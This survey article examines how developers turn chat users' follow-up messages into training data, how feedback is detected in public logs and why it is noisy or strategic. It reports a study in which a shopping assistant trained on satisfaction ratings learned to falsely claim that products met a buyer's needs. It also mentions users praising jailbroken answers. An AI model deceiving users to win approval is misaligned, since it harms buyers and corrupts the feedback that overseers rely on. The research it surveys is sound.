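# Telling Genuine User Preferences from Noisy or Strategic Feedback in Conversations

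## How follow-up messages become training data

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers turn one into a chat assistant by training it further to give answers people find useful. This training requires evidence of what people want, most of which comes from paid annotators who rank or score answers. Another source is the messages users often write after reading an answer, such as corrections, complaints, thanks, or rephrased requests. Researchers have tried to train models on these follow-up messages since at least 2016, but users rarely write them to evaluate the answer. Many have nothing to do with the answer's quality, some praise an answer that served the user badly, and a few are attempts to manipulate the model.

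Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*. A user asks whether water is wet and asks for a YES or NO answer. The model replies, "YES, water is wet." The user writes back, "I said YES or NO only."

A developer can learn three things from those six words. The user is dissatisfied. The problem is the format, since the complaint doesn't dispute the claim about water. The user wanted only the first word of the answer, so the developer can write down the preferred response. A click on a thumbs-down button would have shown only the dissatisfaction. The developer still can't tell from the message whether this user will want one-word answers in later conversations, or whether anyone else wants them.

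The thumbs-down is explicit feedback, a judgement that the user gives through a rating device. The complaint is implicit feedback, evidence about an answer's quality that someone has to infer from what the user says or does next. (Usage varies: Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, call a remark such as "that's wrong" explicit, because it refers openly to the answer. Here it counts as implicit, because the user rated nothing.)

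Developers want implicit feedback mainly because there is so much more of it than explicit feedback. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that annotators cost money and that asking users for ratings interrupts them. People in conversation react to each other's remarks without scoring them. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in a large public chat log. It labeled 26.51% of them as retrying an earlier request while also giving feedback.

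### The unit of data

The basic record is a triple (x, y, o): the conversation so far, the model's answer, and the user's follow-up message. In the example, x is the question about water with its instruction, y is "YES, water is wet." and o is the complaint. For longer conversations Kleine Buening and colleagues number the turns. Before answer number t the model has the history

$$x_t = (o_0, y_1, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}),$$

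where $o_0$ is the opening request. The model draws its answer $y_t$ from the policy $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_t)$, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers, with θ standing for its adjustable weights. Then the user writes $o_t$. That message has two jobs, because it also becomes the last item of $x_{t+1}$, the prompt for the next answer. Most users are thinking about the second job.

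Each answer followed by a user message yields one triple, so a conversation can yield several triples with overlapping histories. The team started with roughly 20,000 conversations and dropped some 6,000 in which the user left after a single answer. The remaining 14,000 yielded about 50,000 triples. The last answer in every conversation yields no triple because the user sent nothing after it, whether they got what they needed or gave up.

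### From scripted teachers to chat logs

Researchers were training dialogue models on follow-up messages before today's assistants existed. Weston (2016), in *Dialog-based Language Learning*, built question-answering tasks with ten kinds of supervision, most of them replies from a scripted teacher, who might say only "No, that's incorrect", supply the right answer or give a hint. He found that a model could learn to answer correctly just by learning to predict the teacher's reply, with no reward signal. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, replaced the script with crowdworkers who chatted with a "self-feeding chatbot". The chatbot estimated from each person's messages how satisfied they were. When the estimate was high, the person's own reply became an example to imitate; when it was low, the chatbot apologised and asked "What should I have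 said instead?" With 20,000 ordinary training examples, the extra data raised the share of correct replies, each picked from 20 candidates, from 30.3% to 39.7%. With the full 131,000 examples, the gain shrank to 1.6 points, from 44.7% to 46.3%. Imitating the user made sense because both sides were making small talk, but it makes much less sense for an assistant, whose users make requests rather than answer them. The field later changed because of scale, when researchers could publish logs of a million conversations with real users.

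### Two public logs and their users

Most of the research uses two of them. For the first, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public web page, without registration, to anyone who agreed in two separate steps that the transcripts could be published. For the second, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, ran a free site with 25 models from April to August 2023 and drew visitors with regular leaderboards of the best ones. Zhao and colleagues measured both logs in the same way:

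| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Users (distinct IP addresses) | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Exchanges per conversation | 2.54 | 2.02 |
| Tokens per user message | 296 | 70 |
| Turns in English | 53% | 78% |
| User turns flagged as toxic | 6.05% | 3.08% (sample of 1,000) |

The datasets' users differ more than the table shows. Zheng and colleagues describe the users in LMSYS-Chat-1M as mostly "LLM hobbyists and researchers" who came to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the log as a set of evaluation sessions in which users enter adversarial and explicit prompts early. Liu and colleagues consider WildChat closer to real needs, with longer exchanges and more complex instructions. The site that collected LMSYS-Chat-1M had three interfaces, including an ordinary chat with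 a single model, and the published log contains conversations from all three but no votes. Liu and colleagues' description of it, in which each user sees two anonymous answers and ranks them, is therefore only partly right.

Neither log is a sample of the general public. WildChat's host, Hugging Face, is a site for programmers, and links on Reddit brought in other users. Zhao and colleagues therefore warn of too many coding questions, though in a sample of 1,000 conversations they found that only 6.7% were about code and 61.9% were about writing help. They also suspect that anonymity attracted people with toxic requests. Coding and software dominate the other log. Some traffic in the logs may not be conversation. *WildVis* (2024), a tool for browsing both logs, shows a distinct cluster of WildChat users generating prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and Zheng and colleagues found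 groups of near-identical messages that scripts may have submitted in bulk.

Both logs are also old. Nearly half the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M are with Vicuna-13B, a small open model that was the site's default, and 76% of WildChat's are with versions of GPT-3.5. Users were complaining about mistakes that current models may no longer make. A larger release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge unexplained spikes in its later traffic and used only conversations from before September 2024.

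Much less is public about what commercial providers do with these messages. Kleine Buening and colleagues write that the information in user interactions is "typically discarded", but they cite nothing for it, so the remark is weak evidence of any company's practice. Zheng and colleagues note that commercial vendors hold vast numbers of user queries and often keep them private for competitive reasons. Even the Meta team trained on WildChat. The published results therefore come from volunteers on two research sites, and it is unclear how well they apply to the hundreds of millions of people who use commercial products.

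### From log to label

Once a log exists, the usual next steps are to detect the feedback, match each piece to the answer it is about, convert it into a form a training method can use, and train on it.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave an open model, Mixtral-8x7B, a description of five kinds of feedback and asked it to copy out any matching passage from the user's messages and name its kind. A script then discarded passages that did not appear in the conversation, which catches invented quotations but not misread ones. They ran this detector on the 334,319 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M that were long enough and obtained 173,859 pieces of feedback. The detector did poorly on conversations that one of the researchers had labelled by hand. It marked 134 passages, of which 58 were right (a precision of 0.43), and missed 43 of the 101 real cases (a recall of 0.58). The researchers argue that many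 of the false alarms are debatable and may still contain useful information about the answer, but by their own labels more than half of the passages the detector marked were not feedback.

Researchers pay little attention to which answer a piece of feedback is about. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, like Liu and colleagues, assign each piece of feedback to the answer just before it, which works for the complaint about water but fails when a user discovers at the fifth message that the code from the first answer does not run. Replacing the original answers creates a different problem. Jin and colleagues did not want to train on GPT's text, so they kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had another model, Llama-3.1-8B, fill in the assistant's side from the surrounding context. As a result, the follow-up messages in their data appear next to answers that the users never saw.

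Follow-up messages can be converted into training data in three ways. The simplest is to label the answer as good or bad, which records whether the feedback was positive or negative but loses its content. The second is to give a model the request, the original answer and the follow-up message, and have it write the answer the user seems to have wanted. Liu and colleagues use a stronger model than the one that gave the original answer. They also have it answer from the request alone for comparison, since a stronger model would do better even without the feedback. Jin and colleagues have Llama revise its own answers and discard any revision that scores below the original on an automatic quality measure. The third way is to update the model directly, without a label or a rewrite. Kleine Buening and colleagues show the model the follow-up message and shift its probabilities towards what it would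 have written with that knowledge.

### Training on the result

Four training methods come up again and again in this literature, and they differ in the data they need.

Supervised fine-tuning continues ordinary next-token training on selected examples, so that the model becomes more likely to produce similar answers. It can't learn from bad answers, which is a serious limitation because users complain far more often than they praise. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found about 15 negative cases for every positive one, and could fine-tune on 8,448 answers from their 173,859 pieces of feedback. The fine-tuned model also picks up the weaknesses of the answers it imitates. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned one model on 39,000 conversations with open models that users had voted for, and another on 45,000 conversations with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, chosen without regard to votes. The model trained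 on the upvoted set scored slightly worse on a standard chat test (5.86 against 6.03 out of 10), though that set was also smaller.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. First, a reward model r(x, y) learns from human comparisons to score answers as people would. Then the policy learns to produce high-scoring answers, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to a frozen starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The first stage is the weak point. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a poorly trained reward model can greatly affect everything after it.

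*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that does without the separate reward model. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. For any reward r, the policy that best balances reward against the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Solved for r, this becomes

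$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of a worse answer $y^-$ from that of a better answer $y^+$. What remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right).$$

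Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

DPO doesn't fit chat logs well because the cancellation requires two answers to the same prompt, and a log normally has one. Jin and colleagues create the second by rewriting the original answer, then use the original as $y^-$ and the revision as $y^+$. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mention that when a user rephrases a request, the first and second answers could also form a pair. This assumes the second answer is better, and they did not train on such pairs.

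Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which *KTO* (2024) introduced, removes the need for pairs. It takes single answers with a label, desirable or undesirable, and compares each one with a reference level $z_0$ instead of with a rival answer. Let $r_\theta(x,y)$ be the log-ratio of the answer's probability under the trained and the starting model, and let $m = \beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)$ be its scaled distance from the reference level. The loss that *SLIME* (2026) sets out then comes to

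$$\ell_{\text{good}} = \lambda_D\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \ell_{\text{bad}} = \lambda_U\,\sigma(m),$$

the first for a desirable answer and the second for an undesirable one. Training therefore pushes m up for good answers and down for bad ones.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer count the scarcer kind of example more heavily, which suits a log with 15 complaints for every message of praise. In the KTO paper's experiments, KTO did as well as or better than methods that need pairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues chose it for this reason, but they also reduced the imbalance themselves. They kept only the complaints in which the user says outright that the answer was wrong, which they assumed were the clearest negative signals, and then discarded some of those.

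## What a follow-up message is evidence of

To train on a follow-up message, a developer has to infer from one user's words how the model should answer everyone. That inference rests on five premises:

1. The message is about the previous answer.
2. The user noticed what was good or bad in that answer.
3. The user wrote what they think.
4. What they think matches what they would want on reflection.
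5. What this user wants holds for other people who ask the same thing.

All five look safe for "I said YES or NO only." For many other messages at least one of them fails.

### How each premise can fail

Users often move on without commenting on the answer. In one of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, a user who has just received a draft email to a teammate asks "What is 27*4?" Jin and colleagues classed about 40% of the user messages in WildChat as new requests. Requests that build on the answer are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues take "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" as a sign that the first plot fell short, but the user may not have thought about labels until they saw the plot. Careful readers disagree about such messages. When two members of Liu's team labelled the same conversations, their agreement on whether a message was feedback was 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, where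 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A user can also judge an answer without seeing what is wrong with it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping adviser on end-of-conversation ratings from a second language model, which played a customer who could not see the product table. When the customer wanted an 8K television, the trained adviser falsely claimed that two of the three sets had 8K resolution. As training went on, the satisfaction ratings rose while the customer's real utility, which counted a purchase without the required feature as −1, fell below zero. No real customers took part in the training, so the result shows how this can happen but doesn't estimate how often real users are fooled.

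Users don't always write what they think. Some thank the model for a useless answer out of politeness, while others use feedback to influence what it does next. Liu and colleagues looked at prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M whose answers had drawn praise, and found many users trying to "jailbreak" the model (get it past its safety rules) and praising it to encourage similar answers. Kleine Buening and colleagues concede that their training method cannot by itself tell adversarial messages from benign ones.

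Sincere reactions may not last, either. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. A model could predict this person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what they value. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found some chat users in a similar position after they had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted. They came back saying things like "it wasn't me".

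Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations that risked distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average. So did conversations in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Where users had acted on the assistant's judgement instead of their own, often with regret, the share was well below average. Ratings therefore seem to pick up regret once the user feels it, and to miss harm the user hasn't recognised. (Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.)

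Finally, a user's feedback can accurately reflect their own preferences but not other people's. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated one user who wanted concise, casual, beginner-friendly answers and another who wanted detailed, professional, expert-level ones. A complaint from either is good evidence of what that user wants, but applying it to the other user's answers would make them worse. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps each user's feedback separate instead of pooling it.

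### Names for the failures

A follow-up message reveals a genuine preference when it is about the answer and the user noticed what mattered, wrote what they think, and would stand by it on reflection. If other people who ask the same thing would want something else, the preference is still genuine, but it is an individual taste and belongs only in a personalised model.

Noise includes messages about something other than the model's response and judgements by users who missed what mattered. It also includes polite thank-yous, because users don't write them to influence the model. Momentary approval or disapproval is a sincere reaction that the user would take back on reflection. Strategic feedback is what a user writes to influence the model instead of giving their real view.

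That last definition needs a test, since nearly every follow-up aims at some effect, even a sincere request such as "add a title." One test is whether the user would have written the same message if they had held the opposite opinion of the answer. A saboteur would have, but someone who wants a title wouldn't. By this test, a jailbreaker who praises a forbidden answer because they are delighted with it is sincere, though the developer still ignores the praise because the answer is harmful. The praise is strategic if the jailbreaker finds the answer useless and only wants to get the model to continue.

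The border between an unnoticed fault and momentary approval is thin. Liang and colleagues compare two averages of the same user's utility U, which in simplified form are

$$V_{\text{now}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim b}\,[U(w)], \qquad V_{\text{later}} = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P}\,[U(w)].$$

Here w is the state of the world, b is what the user believes about it after the conversation, and P is a forecast made without looking at the answer. An answer can raise $V_{\text{now}}$ just by making b more optimistic. This is what happened with the television buyer. Checking the specification alone would have changed the buyer's verdict, so the case counts here as an unnoticed fault. The smoker doesn't fit this pattern because the smoker already has the facts, so better information closes only part of the overall gap between approval and reflective preference.

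Take the message "make it shorter". If the answer was padded, every premise holds and the model should learn to pad less. Here are five other causes:

| Why the user writes "make it shorter" | What fails | Name | What to train on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text must fit on a label, which the user hadn't mentioned | The message is about a new constraint | Noise | Nothing about the first answer |
| The user skimmed and missed that the last paragraph answers half the question | The user didn't notice what was good | Noise | Keep the paragraph |
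| The user wants the safety warnings gone and gives length as the excuse | The user didn't write what they think | Strategic feedback | Nothing about length |
| The user is tired and cuts steps they will need tomorrow | The wish won't survive reflection | Momentary disapproval | Keep the steps |
| The user likes every answer short, and most people asking this want detail | The wish doesn't hold for others | Individual taste | Shorter answers for this user |

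Usually the assistant should just shorten the text, since the user asked. The cause matters for what the developer trains into the model afterwards.

"Make it shorter" is also one of Wang and colleagues' examples of feedback. They accept that a single message may reflect a task moving forward, a change of topic or a factual correction, and that the model may misunderstand it. They assume only that interventions help on average:

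$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_u(Y_t, x_0) - R_u(Y_{t-1}, x_0) \,\big|\, \text{message } t \text{ carries feedback}\big] > 0,$$

where $R_u$ is user u's satisfaction, $x_0$ the original request, and $Y_{t-1}$ and $Y_t$ the answers before and after the message. They then average the changes over many of one user's conversations, so that one-off causes fade. The label in the table would drop out. Tiredness every evening would not, and neither would a steady campaign against warnings, because averaging finds whatever recurs. Their test of the whole method used 40 simulated users built from LinkedIn profiles, so it is not yet clear which of these causes dominates in real people's messages.

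### How strong is a complaint?

All of this fits into one observation model. The probability of a message o depends on the quality q of the answer, on the user's aims a, skill s and honesty h, and on the context c:

$$P(o \mid x, y, c) = \sum_{q,a,s,h} P(q,a,s,h \mid x,y,c)\; P(o \mid x, y, q,a,s,h,c).$$

Skill here means the ability to spot and describe a fault. Context includes the site where the conversation takes place, because "that's wrong" may come from a visitor testing whether the model changes its answer when challenged, or from someone whose spreadsheet is broken.

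Kleine Buening and colleagues use a much simpler model to derive a link between follow-up messages and the user's hidden reward. Each possible message has a baseline probability that doesn't depend on the answer, and the model adjusts it by a factor that grows exponentially with what the user stands to gain from how the conversation continues. The model has no separate terms for the user's skill or honesty, and the team calls its assumptions idealized.

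An invented example shows what the extra terms do. Suppose 30% of answers are faulty, and users complain about 50% of the faulty answers and 20% of the sound ones. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{complaint}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.15}{0.29} \approx 52\%.$$

A complaint raises the probability that an answer is faulty from 30% to about 52%, so a developer who marks every answer that draws a complaint as bad will be wrong almost half the time.

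If 5% of users complain 90% of the time whatever the answer, the complaint rate becomes 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 52% for faulty answers and 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 23.5% for sound ones. The probability of a fault after a complaint falls to 0.156 / 0.3205, or about 49%. These users write 14% of all complaints but lower this probability only modestly, because they are spread evenly across faulty and sound answers.

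But if half the users asking about some topic complain whether or not the answer is faulty, a complaint there means a fault only 35% of the time, hardly more than the developer's starting estimate of 30%. Indiscriminate complaints can't push the figure below 30%, since they only dilute the honest ones, but targeted complaints can. If that half instead complains about 90% of the sound answers and never about a faulty one, the probability of a fault after a complaint drops to 16%, and the developer would do better to treat a complaint on that topic as evidence that the answer was sound.

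### Why the log alone can't settle the cause

The example took the rates as known. A developer with a log knows only how often users complained, and very different situations produce the same figure (these numbers are invented too):

| Faulty answers | Complaints about faulty ones | Complaints about sound ones | Complaints overall | Chance that a complaint means a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 20% | 29% | 52% |
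| 10% | 92% | 22% | 29% | 32% |
| 58% | 50% | 0% | 29% | 100% |
| 0% | – | 29% | 29% | 0% |

Statisticians call a quantity unidentifiable when different values of it fit the same data equally well. Reading the messages helps somewhat, because a pasted error message is better evidence than "this is bad", and the developer can run the code to check the complaint. But running the code adds information from outside the log, and there is no such check for "make it shorter".

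*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general result of this kind. It models a person's observed behaviour as $\pi = p(R)$, where the reward function R is what the person wants and the planner p turns wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward is.

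Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out such silly planners, because some of the silly pairs are among the simplest. Any sensible pair (p, R) also has a twin of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and always acts against their own wants. In a chat log, the twin of a user who complains about answers they dislike is a user who complains about answers they like. A bigger log wouldn't tell the two users apart, since the argument already assumes that the observer knows the person's behaviour completely.

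People still understand each other's complaints most of the time. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared "normative assumptions" about wants and behaviour, which observation alone can't supply. Learning from follow-ups is therefore still possible, but a developer has to supply assumptions, and the preferences inferred depend on them.

Knowing how people's biases work would help in inferring their preferences, but it isn't always enough. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) assumes that someone who knew a person's irrationality and behaviour could deduce their preferences. This fails for a person whose behaviour doesn't depend on their preferences, because they would act the same way whatever they wanted. It can also fail in more realistic cases. Many people would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.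 Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that, for people who discount the future this way, behaviour generally doesn't contain enough information to work out which course of action would be best for them.

Evans and colleagues state their assumptions explicitly. They list the kinds of people they consider possible, each with their own wants, beliefs, susceptibility to temptation and randomness, and use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each kind is given the observed choices. In one test, a simulated person walks to a doughnut shop twice and to a vegetarian café once. Under a model that allows for temptation, the probability that the person prefers the café is 0.59. Under a model without temptation, the same three walks imply that the person prefers doughnuts and that the café visit was random.

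Another way is to pick one signal and fix its meaning in advance. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this for Twitter, where people may reply out of anger or view a tweet out of temptation. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, they assumed that a user who clicks "See less often" almost certainly doesn't value the tweet. They combined this with rougher assumptions about how often people value recommended tweets to estimate how strongly other behaviours indicate value. By their estimate, retweets are better evidence of value than replies, and replies are better evidence than clicks.

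A thumbs-down might serve as the anchor for chat if people press it only when they are sure and mean it. A thumbs-up would be a poor anchor for reflective preference because the risky conversations in Sharma and colleagues' data scored so well. Every message calibrated against it would be misread in the same way.

### Users who leave

Some users send no follow-up message. WildChat conversations average 2.54 exchanges, so about 39% of answers are the last in their conversation and yield no training triple.

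A departure is not always a sign of satisfaction. In the earlier example, 29% of users complain. Suppose another 36% leave and the remaining 35% go on to something else. If 50% of users with a faulty answer leave and 30% of those with a sound one do, a departure raises the probability of a fault from 30% to 42%. If those rates are 15% and 45%, a departure lowers it to 12.5%. The logs are identical in both cases, so a developer would need other information, such as a short survey of people who left, to tell them apart.

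Missing messages also make the log unrepresentative. Suppose 30% of users find the answers too long and half of them say so, while the other 70% like the length and don't mention it. Every comment about length is then a request for shorter answers, and a developer who shortens them makes the product worse for most users.

*Human irrationality* (2021) proves that in some decision problems a perfectly rational agent's behaviour carries no information about its reward, while the behaviour of an agent that is irrational in the right way reveals the reward completely. By analogy, a user who leaves as soon as another message isn't worth typing gives the developer almost no evidence of their preferences. A user who stays to argue with a chatbot they will never use again gives more, but may not be representative of those who leave.

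Rating buttons have the same problem. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of risky conversations in their rated data grew between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not attribute the rise to any one cause. The models may have changed, or the users, or only the kind of user who leaves ratings. For instance, if models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people leave ratings about mistakes, and other conversations make up more of the sample. They add that some users may feel regret and never mention it to the assistant.

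## What users' follow-up messages contain

Published estimates of the share of follow-up messages that contain feedback range from 18% to 92%, and both figures come from WildChat. The teams defined feedback differently and sampled different conversations. Some labelled the messages by hand, and others used a model.

### Sorting the messages

Don-Yehiya and colleagues sort feedback into five types, four negative and one positive. One of the researchers read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, excluded those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 cases of feedback in 77 of the remaining 223 conversations.

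| Type | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | "By house, I mean apartments, not condo" | 37 |
| Asking for clarification | "Are you sure?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error, with a correction | "No. I wanted you to…" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error, without a correction | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Positive | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The types of feedback overlap. The remark about apartments, which Liu and colleagues gave their detector as an example of rephrasing, could equally be a correction. A second annotator relabelled 68 of the conversations, and the two annotators' agreement on whether a message was feedback had a kappa of 0.65. Where both saw feedback, they chose the same type 79% of the time. Liu and colleagues count "asking for clarification" as negative, though they describe it as a sign that the answer was heading in the right direction. It makes up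 about a quarter of their negative cases.

Don-Yehiya's team borrowed the negative types from Petrak and colleagues but dropped the one for users who ignore an error and carry on. Nobody can recognise that type without first knowing that the answer contained an error. Ignoring errors seems to be common. In a sample of 100 conversations with Hancock's self-feeding chatbot, Petrak's team marked 48 errors by the bot and only 11 pieces of feedback.

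Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, instead ask whether a message shows that the user and the model understand each other. They use the term "grounding acts" for the moves people make to reach that understanding. To address a misunderstanding, a user may repair it ("Just give me the story, nothing else"), reformulate the request, or restart in a new session. A clarification tries to settle something that is still uncertain. Other acts move the conversation forward, such as an acknowledgement, an expected next turn, or a "follow-up" that builds on what came before. Liu and colleagues don't consider next turns and follow-ups feedback, but they match the other acts to the five feedback types.

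Shaikh's example of a follow-up is "Can you make it longer?", said after the opening of a story. The user has understood the story and wants more of it. But *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* gives "Can the opening be a bit more inviting?" as an example of feedback, and the two requests don't seem different in kind. *Feedback by Design* (2026) would count both as feedback, because its definition includes any "evaluative, corrective, or guiding content" meant to shape what the system writes next.

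Two schemes can use the same name for a category but define it differently. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), a user who requests clarification did not understand the answer ("I'm confused about your last point"). In Don-Yehiya's scheme, a user who requests clarification understood the answer well enough but doubts it or expected more. At first, Shaikh's three annotators disagreed mostly about clarifications and follow-ups, and they reached a kappa of 0.71 only after discussing the cases and labelling them again.

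### How often feedback occurs

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations, one of which they later dropped. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the share of messages with feedback rises steeply as the conversation goes on. In WildChat it is high from the start:

| Position of the user's message | With feedback, LMSYS-Chat-1M | With feedback, WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 | 30 of 34 |
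| Third | 26 of 32 | 24 of 30 |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 | 26 of 29 |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 | 85 of 86 |

That comes to 72% of the messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 92% of those from WildChat. Very little of it was praise. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half the conversations. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.74 for distinguishing positive, negative and no feedback, and 0.60 when they also had to name the type of complaint.

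These conversations are not typical of either log. Don-Yehiya's team had already found feedback in the ones from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Liu and colleagues say they drew the ones from WildChat at random, but 30 of the 34 reached a third user message, a high share for a log that averages 2.54 exchanges per conversation. Feedback accumulates in long conversations, perhaps because satisfied users have less reason to continue.

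Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to label 10,000 follow-up messages from the larger WildChat release. About 82% were labelled neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive. The researchers then read 200 of the messages. About 86% of the neutral ones were new requests unrelated to the answer, and the rest were follow-up questions about it.

Several choices lower this count. Peng instructed the model to use only "strong and explicit evidence" and to label a follow-up question neutral unless it contained a clear sign of approval or disapproval. Liu's request for a label on the y-axis would therefore count as neutral. The model also received only the user's last two messages and the answer between them, so it could not detect when a user was repeating a request from earlier in the conversation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that recognising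 a rephrased request requires the whole conversation.

Peng's team also filtered the log before sampling, dropping conversations with histories of more than 20 turns and "queries" of fewer than five words. It is unclear from the paper whether the five-word minimum applied to follow-up messages. If it did, it removed messages such as "Thank you" and "That's incorrect" before the count.

Other counts fall in between. Jin and colleagues classified WildChat messages, 27% of which were opening requests and so couldn't be feedback. Of the rest, 55% were new requests, 36% retried an earlier request with feedback, 7% retried one without feedback, and 2% were positive. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found concrete feedback in 30.5% of follow-up messages. Another 33.1% referred back to an earlier turn without giving feedback ("And does George like it too?"), and 36.4% were new requests.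 Shaikh and colleagues report that 18% of user turns in WildChat and Bing Chat, Microsoft's chat service, were repairs, 5% reformulations and 6% clarifications.

A fair estimate is that between a fifth and two fifths of follow-up messages in an ordinary log contain feedback. The lower end is safer for a developer who wants clear cases. Liu's much higher figures come from long conversations and conversations chosen for their feedback.

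All these teams find praise rare, but its share also depends on how it is defined. When Peng and colleagues built their training data, they added a category for users who take up the answer with interest ("Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?"). Judging from their figures, about 55,000 of the final 186,000 examples were positive. That is between two and three negative messages for every positive one, compared with 17 in the first count. Some of these positive labels may reflect the labelling model's opinion rather than the user's, because the instructions allowed the model to judge the answer itself when a message was unclear and to mark a good answer as positive.

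### How well models detect feedback

A million conversations are too many to label by hand, so the training data depends on automatic detectors. Fewer than half of the passages marked by the Mixtral detector that Don-Yehiya and colleagues used in 2024 were correct, and it named the correct type for only 38 of those 58 correct passages. Liu and colleagues wrote a new prompt with worked examples for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from the same year. With this prompt, the model had 61.1% precision and 35.9% recall on their fully labelled conversations.

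GPT-4o-mini's precision of 61% was lower than the share of scored messages that contained feedback, which was 67% in the same results. Marking every message as feedback without reading any would have given a precision of 67% and a recall of 100%. Of the messages that GPT-4o-mini did not mark, 71% contained feedback, so the messages it marked were slightly less likely to contain feedback than the unmarked ones.

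Liu's tables are inconsistent, though. The results for the older prompt, supposedly on the same conversations, imply that 84% of the messages contained feedback. That prompt's precision was 76%, so it too did worse than marking every message. But the averages for three-way labelling are possible only if about 75% of the messages contained no feedback. In that case, the new prompt's negative labels were right 30% of the time in a set where about 25% of the messages were negative, which is hardly better than guessing. Liu's rate of feedback would also be close to Peng's 18%, so some of the gap between the two teams may be a reporting error.

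These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since current models read conversations far better than GPT-4o-mini did. There is less published evidence on the accuracy of newer detectors. Peng and colleagues say that gpt-oss-120b labelled positive and negative messages with high accuracy, but they give no figure. They checked 200 messages by hand, and if these had the same mix as the full sample, only about 34 were negative and two were positive.

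Accuracy depends on the task as well as the model. Shaikh and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini, to label grounding acts, and it reached an average F1 score of 0.75 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). They tested it on only 10 conversations from each of three datasets. The larger GPT-4o gave nearly identical results, which suggests that a bigger model alone would not have helped much. Disagreement between annotators also limits how well a detector can score. The kappa between careful readers was 0.60, so many of a detector's "errors" are labels that another person would also have chosen.

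### Rules that go by the type of message

In a technical disclosure, *Improving Large Language Model Responses Using Implicit Feedback from Conversational Refinement Metrics*, Chugh, Mone and colleagues (2025) propose a simple rule for labeling answers. An answer counts as a failure if the user's next message refines the request, and as meeting the user's goal if the user asks a follow-up question. They would use these labels to train the model to give fewer answers that lead users to refine their requests.

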